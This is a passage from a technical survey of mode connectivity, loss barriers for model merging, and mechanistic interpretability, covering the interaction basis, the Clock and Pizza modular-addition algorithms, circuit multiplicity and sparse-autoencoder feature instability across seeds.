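The function may still change along a path of constant loss. Garipov and colleagues tested this with ensembles. Combining two networks with identical outputs gives the same error as either one alone, so any improvement means their outputs differ. They took a curve between two ResNet-164 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and combined one endpoint with networks further and further along the curve. The ensemble's error began to fall about a tenth of the way along. From about four tenths onward, the ensemble was as good as one made from the two endpoints.

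They also combined 50 networks from a path with a single corner. The error was 21.0%, the same as for an ensemble of three independently trained networks. An ensemble of the endpoints had an error of 22.0%, and a single network about 24.4%. The networks along the path therefore made predictions different enough that combining them reduced the error.

These differences must lie mostly outside the training data. The training error stayed below 1% along the path, so any two networks on it gave the same answer for at least 98% of the training images. The test error was around 25%, so the networks could disagree on a much larger share of the test images.

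Constant accuracy can be even less informative than constant loss. Garipov and colleagues describe a path between any two ReLU networks of the same architecture without batch normalization (a method that standardizes activations). Along this path, the first network's weights shrink to zero, then the second network's weights grow from zero. Multiplying the weights in each of n layers by t, and the biases in layer i by tⁱ, shrinks the logits by a factor of tⁿ without changing their order. The predicted classes are therefore those of the first network until the weights reach zero, and those of the second network afterward. Except at zero, accuracy never falls below that of the worse endpoint, however different the two networks are. The loss does change along the path. With ten classes, it reaches about 2.3 at zero, where all the classes are equally likely.

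Accuracy can also improve while some individual answers get worse. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) interpolated between 50 pairs of aligned ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths. At 16 times the usual width, moving one network's weights 10% of the way toward the other's raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without alignment, the same interpolation lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. Moving the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect.

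The mixture and the nearer endpoint predicted different classes for about 120 of the 10,000 test images, more than the small gain suggests. The mixture corrected about 60 of the endpoint's mistakes and introduced about 40 new ones, and the remaining changes were from one wrong class to another. When the two differed, the mixture usually predicted the endpoint's second-ranked class.

To test whether the mixture simply acts as an ensemble, Kiss and colleagues measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of an equal ensemble of the two networks. Near the endpoints, mixing in some of the other network's weights reduced this divergence, but much less than mixing the logits did. The corrected answers also matched the other network's first choice barely more often than an unrelated third network's. These results don't contradict Ito and colleagues, since Kiss and colleagues aligned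 their networks and used the weak weight decay at which the layerwise formula fails.

Properties of the weights can also change along a low-loss path. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-2 models trained with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which produce weight matrices with visibly different singular values. Straight lines between the models had large barriers, but the researchers found other paths with low loss. Paths between models trained with the same optimizer preserved that optimizer's typical pattern of singular values. Along paths from AdamW to Muon models, the pattern changed smoothly from one optimizer's to the other's.

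### Paths between different mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether low-loss paths can connect networks that rely on different features of their inputs. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. For example, a new background should affect the loss of a network that relies on the background but not the loss of one that recognizes objects by shape.

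Researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained without it used the image itself. The researchers easily found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering the units. They also note that, in a sufficiently large network, some low-loss path always connects two minima, whatever mechanisms the networks use, so a curved path is no evidence that two networks work alike.

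Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no symmetry of the architecture can remove the barrier on the straight line between them. The swapped absolute-value network would be a counterexample without the condition about symmetries, but that condition also makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a remaining barrier may only mean that the search missed the right alignment. ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width are a difficult case, because Kiss and colleagues found large barriers between them after reordering, even though they were trained on the same data in the same way. Lubana and colleagues expected symmetries other than reordering to matter little, but the results of Theus and colleagues make this doubtful for transformers.

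The converse of the conjecture is false, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, in a linear model trained with squared error, every point on the straight line between any two perfect solutions is also a perfect solution, even if one solution uses the background and the other uses the shape.

Fine-tuning experiments gave the conjecture some support. The researchers took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on clean images, which did not contain it. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their originals and kept relying on the box. One network had originally been trained on data in which 60% of the images contained the box. After fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, it scored 75.7% on clean images and 23.6% on images with the box in a random position. When the researchers kept the box but replaced the image, the network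 chose the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

The researchers then added two aims to the fine-tuning objective: to create a barrier between the old and new weights, and to make the average representation of each class the same with and without the box. The resulting network scored 74.1% on clean images and 73.4% with the box in a random position. When the image was replaced, it followed the box 8.8% of the time, which is about chance. Both additions contributed to this result, so it doesn't show that a barrier alone is enough to change a network's mechanism.

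Lubana and colleagues also propose a stricter kind of path, which they call mechanistically connected. Along such a path, the loss must stay low on the altered inputs as well as the original ones. None of the paths they tried between the two kinds of network met this standard. The standard still constrains only the loss, so two networks on such a path could make different mistakes.

We can test whether the function stays the same along a path γ(t) by comparing every network on the path with the first one, γ(0). Let D(t) be the expected KL divergence between γ(0) and γ(t), with γ(0) as the reference. The path preserves the outputs within a tolerance ε if D(t) never exceeds ε. For classifiers, we can also track how often γ(0) and γ(t) disagree. Using altered inputs as well as ordinary ones would combine this test with the one Lubana and colleagues propose.

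The toy networks show why we need both the final and the maximum value of D along the path. The third row of the table uses the training example x = 1 with target 1.5. In every row, we treat each output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1.

| Endpoints | Path | Loss barrier | D at the end | Largest D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| and its swapped copy | straight | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| \|x\| and its swapped copy, with an idle third unit | detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
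| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | straight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the two endpoints compute the same function, but networks on the straight path between them compute different ones. In the third row, the loss never rises above its value at the endpoints, although the output doubles.

### Loss barriers as a criterion for merging

Loss barriers are more useful for deciding whether to merge two models by averaging their weights. *Model Merging* (2026) treats the barrier as the key metric in its account of linear connectivity. People who merge models usually want one network that performs well and needs no more compute to run than either original. The originals don't need to agree, and the merged network may benefit from their differences. The loss along the line between the two sets of weights directly measures how well the possible merged networks perform, whereas relying on the KL divergence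 between the originals could mean rejecting a merge that would work.

Merging two networks gives up some of the accuracy gain of an ensemble, but it requires running only one network instead of two. In one comparison by Kiss and colleagues, the original networks were about 95.0% accurate. The best weighted average of their weights reached 95.2%, and an ensemble of their logits reached 95.8%.

For this purpose, though, the maximum over the whole line is often the wrong number, because the merged model uses only one value of λ and a high loss elsewhere on the line doesn't affect it. A barrier of zero doesn't guarantee an improvement either. If the original losses are 0.2 and 0.6 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.4, the barrier there is zero, but the merged model is worse than the better original. Comparing the loss of the chosen mixture with that of the better original is more useful.

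The data used for this comparison should resemble the inputs the merged network will receive. If two networks both rely on the box in Lubana and colleagues' images, the merged network could pass a test on images with the box but fail on images without it.

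## How the choice changes what an interpretation explains

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its weights and activations. An interpretation may be true of only one weight setting, of every setting related to it by symmetry, or of every network that computes the same function.

"The first hidden unit responds to positive inputs" is true of the absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but becomes false if we swap its two hidden units. "One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones" stays true after swapping or rescaling. But it is false of the network 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1, which also outputs |x| for every input between −1 and 1, because neither of its hidden units responds only to negative inputs. "The network removes the sign of its input" is true of all these networks on that range, but doesn't describe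 their hidden units.

### The case for ignoring the parameterization

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if changing a network's weights doesn't change its behavior, a description of the network shouldn't change either. In an attention head, for example, W_V and W_O affect the output only through their product W_V W_O, so a pattern in W_V alone may reflect an arbitrary choice among equivalent matrices. They expect a description that doesn't depend on such choices to be easier to understand, because it leaves out weights that play no part in the computation.

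It isn't enough to remove the known symmetries of the architecture, because a trained network usually has further freedom that depends on its data. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of this freedom, or degeneracy, and don't claim that the list is complete:

- **Dependent activations.** These create the data-dependent symmetries that Bürgin and colleagues studied. If three units in a layer always satisfy h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on the data and the next layer has 100 units, this gives 100 free directions in parameter space.
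- **Dependent gradients.** Suppose the output depends on the inputs to two units only through their sum. A small change of weights that raises one unit's input and lowers the other's equally then has no effect. Larger changes may have one, so these directions aren't always completely free.
- **ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.** If two units are always on or off together, they act as a linear map whenever they are on, and we can mix them and undo the mixing in the next layer.

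The third source can change what an interpretation says about individual units. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and both inputs are always positive in the data. We can replace the first unit with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and change the outgoing weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The output on the data is still x₁ + x₂, but a hidden unit now does the addition instead of the output layer, which ignores the other unit. The networks can differ on inputs outside the data. On (−1, 2), for example, the original network outputs 2 and the new one outputs 1.

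Bushnaq and colleagues address this problem for dependent activations by arguing that weight decay pushes unused weights toward zero, so a trained network should tend to ignore directions that never occurred in its data. This makes large differences outside the data less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### The interaction basis

To remove the first two kinds of freedom, Bushnaq and colleagues describe each layer's activations in new coordinates, which they call the interaction basis. The construction has three steps:

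1. Find the principal directions of the activations over the dataset, drop those in which the activations are always zero, and scale the rest to the same average size.
2. Calculate the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to these scaled coordinates. Average the products of the gradients into a matrix M, and rotate the coordinates to line up with M's eigenvectors.
3. Drop the directions with an eigenvalue of zero, which don't affect the output, and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

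In symbols, the new coordinates of an activation vector f are

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U f,

where U and D hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of ffᵀ, and V and Λ hold those of M.

Suppose we apply an invertible linear map to a layer's activations and undo it in the next weight matrix. After step 1, the old and new coordinates can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Step 2 removes this difference, except for the signs of the coordinates, as long as M has no repeated eigenvalues.

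In the one-unit network with x = 1 as its only input, the hidden activation is w and the gradient of the output with respect to that activation is a. Step 1 scales the activation to 1, which changes the gradient to aw, and step 3 gives a final coordinate of aw. This coordinate is 1 at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and 2 at (2, 1).

In this example the coordinate equals the output. This is true in the last hidden layer of any network with a single linear output, because the gradient there is the same for every input and M has only one nonzero eigenvalue. If we treat the bias as an extra activation that always equals 1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, both absolute-value networks have |x| as their only coordinate in that layer. We therefore can't tell from the basis that one network has a unit for negative inputs and the other doesn't. The basis can preserve more detail in earlier layers or when there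 are several outputs.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant that uses gradients of the next layer's coordinates instead of the final outputs. It compared this basis with ordinary principal components, which ignore what later layers use. In the middle layer of five small transformers trained on modular addition, about 14 principal components had no apparent effect on later layers, compared with 3 directions in the new basis. In small image classifiers, a single direction in the new basis separated animals from vehicles. Setting each image's value in that direction to the average for its true group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

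The method did not make language models easier to interpret. In GPT2-small, the four most important directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the principal components gave very similar results. Most of the other directions the researchers examined made little sense. They suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, in which case no basis with one coordinate per dimension could separate them. If so, the method failed because it assumes that such a basis can separate the features, which the invariance argument does not require. Still, the tests on language models gave no evidence that invariant descriptions are easier to understand.

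### Same answers, different algorithms

The main objection to describing only the function is that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The difference matters if we want to predict how an edit will change the network's outputs. If we delete the unit ReLU(x), the original absolute-value network outputs 0 for positive inputs, while the alternative network outputs −x.

The best-known dispute about different mechanisms concerns modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock face, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The networks represented each number a as the point at angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to continue from there:

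- The "Clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the point at angle w(a + b). It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).
- The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points. The average lies at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the center, on the line through the center at angle w(a + b)/2. The network then doubles the angle and gives each answer the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)).

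Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the Pizza score is weak when the two points are nearly opposite. With k = 1, its extra factor is 1 if the two numbers are equal but only 0.027 for 0 and 29. The networks combine several circles with different values of k, which makes up for this weakness.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the Pizza algorithm to a transformer with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally, and the Clock algorithm to one with standard attention. The table compares the two networks. Gradient symmetry is 1 if an answer's score responds the same way to both numbers' representations. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b.

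| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

These networks choose the same answers, but their logits follow different patterns. If both give their chosen answers probabilities near 1, the KL divergence between them may be tiny even though their logits differ. The case therefore shows that networks with the same predictions can compute them differently, but it doesn't show this for networks with the same logits.

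The Pizza account also leaves part of the network unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by listing the feed-forward layer's outputs for all inputs. They described what this layer computes but not how its units compute it.

### One algorithm after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set, and only one number in that range belongs to both sets.

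A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but the networks do something similar. Each first-layer unit responds to the inputs as a sine wave of some frequency, so it is active only for numbers that lie close together on its own circle. Units with different frequencies narrow down the answer in different ways, and only the correct answer fits them all. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for addition modulo n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the others. When they replaced the units' activations with fitted sine waves, the networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of architectures and training settings.

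McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that implement the same search algorithm with different data structures. This account is compatible with the more detailed one by Zhong and colleagues. But McCracken's abstract description leaves out how the score depends on a − b, so we can't use it to predict which pairs of numbers are difficult for a network.

A second paper makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer also have nearly the same internal representations. In their model, a first-layer unit receives the input

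cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If φ = φ′ in every unit of a given frequency, the inputs to these units depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza average, and they fill a disc. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the inputs depend on four coordinates and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case can produce the single circle of the Clock algorithm.

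Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on a standard-attention network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of units with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. The maximum mean discrepancy between the results for the two kinds of transformer was about 0.02, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 between each transformer and a simpler network without attention.

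This is good evidence against the Clock as a description of the first-layer units. However, Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the scores, and similar first-layer representations don't explain why a − b affected the correct answer's score so much less in the standard-attention network. One test would be to check how accurately the disc coordinates alone predict that network's scores.

The claim of a universal algorithm also depends on a loose notion of sameness. One architecture, which receives the two numbers' representations side by side, learned the torus instead of the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the two shapes in one family because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But this projection discards the information about which number came first. Projection is also a one-way relation, so it can't define "the same representation".

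### How many explanations fit one network?

Even a single weight setting may have many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for an exhaustive search for explanations, which the paper carried out in two ways.

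They first listed every circuit, or subnetwork, that classified the test inputs correctly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labelings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

In the second approach, the researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of units that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the units' activations on one input into the network's run on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to map them onto the network.

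As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest, partly because two circuits count separately even if they differ only in one unnecessary connection. The circuit test is also lenient, because it compares only the predicted classes, and XOR has just four input combinations, apart from added noise. Requiring a circuit's numerical output to match the full network's would probably eliminate many of the 85.

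A stricter comparison of outputs can't help us choose between labelings of the same circuit, though, because the labelings all describe the same weights, activations and outputs. We would need a criterion for the explanations themselves, such as simplicity, although simplicity did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

They also ask whether we need a unique explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may be equally useful. But someone who wants to show that a network doesn't contain some unwanted mechanism has to rule out alternative explanations.

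### Scoring a circuit by its loss or its outputs

In larger networks, researchers can't list every circuit, so they often use ablation. They remove components, for example by setting their activations to zero, and measure how much some score changes. The original network stays fixed, and the choice of score determines what the circuit has to preserve.

A circuit scored by its KL divergence from the original network has to reproduce the original's outputs, including its mistakes, while a circuit scored by loss only has to perform as well as the original. The two language models in the earlier example (probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.8 and 0.3125) have the same average loss, but the KL divergence between them averages at least about 0.15 nats.

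The difference matters most when removing a component improves the network. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this is true of some parts of a modular-addition transformer. Under the loss criterion, these parts are noise that an explanation can leave out, but under the KL criterion they contribute to the behavior we are trying to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues would count two such transformers as computing the same function "up to noise" if their outputs match once these parts are removed.

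To test the local interaction basis, Bushnaq and colleagues removed as many connections as they could while keeping the accuracy of the small models, or the loss of the language models, within a set limit. In GPT2-small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between features in adjacent layers before the loss rose by 0.1, a limit they describe as arbitrary. A similar loss doesn't mean that the remaining network made similar predictions, so the number of connections they could remove could have been different if they had instead limited the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

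A circuit can also contain information that the network doesn't fully use. Konda looked for a small circuit in one of the 50 elliptic-curve models, chosen because its predictions were the most typical of the group. A new linear classifier trained on 20 of the 512 units in the second feed-forward layer distinguished the two kinds of curve with a score of 0.992, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20 units and the model's own outgoing weights, the score was 0.956. This lower score is closer to a measure of what the model does with the information, whereas the new classifier's score shows what the representation contains.

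The models make very similar predictions, but the same detailed explanation may not fit all of them. In every model, the first layer gave more weight on average to inputs at prime-numbered positions than to those at composite positions, but the ratio ranged from about 2 to 50. This general pattern therefore holds for the whole group, while a claim about 20 particular units applies only to one setting of the weights.

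### Parts that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition explains a network by dividing its weights into parts. Several designers of the interaction basis published two such methods in 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both write the weights as a sum,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and look for parts such that a few are enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input. The first requirement ties the explanation to one weight setting, and the second ties it to that network's outputs on the data.

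The same sum can be split into parts in different ways. For example, we can split a 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, into one part that passes on the first coordinate and another that passes on the second. We can also split it along the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). If only one coordinate is nonzero at a time, the first split needs one part per input and the second needs both. If the inputs lie along the diagonals, the reverse is true. The best decomposition therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

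A decomposition can still work after we change the weights using a symmetry of the architecture. For example, if we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, we can rescale every part in the same way, and each combination of parts will compute the same function as before. However, the attribution-based method also penalizes the size of the parts to favor simple ones. Rescaling changes these sizes, so a different decomposition could get the best score.

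The parts found in one network don't carry over to every network with the same function. The two absolute-value networks, for example, have different weights to divide up, and no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. We want these parts when explaining a particular network, but they are details of one implementation when explaining the function.

### Features that change with the seed

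Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding interpretable features in language models. They are small networks that approximate an activation vector h as a weighted sum of learned directions,

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢeᵢ,

where only a few of the coefficients zᵢ are nonzero for any given token. Each direction eᵢ is a candidate feature, such as "words that express frequency". The language model stays fixed during this training, so its weights, outputs and activations are the same in every run.

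The features can still differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both matched those of the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

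*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that previous studies found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2, but with smaller autoencoders and a different activation function. In their own tests, larger autoencoders shared fewer features. The older ReLU design, which penalizes the size of the coefficients, gave more consistent features than the newer TopK design, which keeps only the k largest.

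Someone who searches a single autoencoder for all of a model's features, for example to check that the model will never lie, could miss a feature that would appear in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. In a group of nine autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight, and some of these were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

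The conclusion is less pessimistic if we compare the spaces that features span instead of individual features. Consider the three coordinate axes and the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two sets share no features, even though both span the whole three-dimensional space.

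Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that something similar happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. They also mattered less individually. Removing them from the reconstructed activations harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The comparison used fewer stable features to roughly correct for unstable ones being active less often.

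Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features rarely matched one by one across runs but spanned similar subspaces. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one autoencoder also worked almost equally well on another. But the effective dimension of these subspaces is about 60% of the full space. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would each capture about 60% of the other's variance by chance, so only overlap above that is evidence of shared structure.

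If we count two autoencoders as the same when their features span the same subspace, much of the dependence on the seed may disappear. But we would then have to replace any claim that the model has a particular feature with a claim about the subspace, because another seed could divide that subspace into different features.
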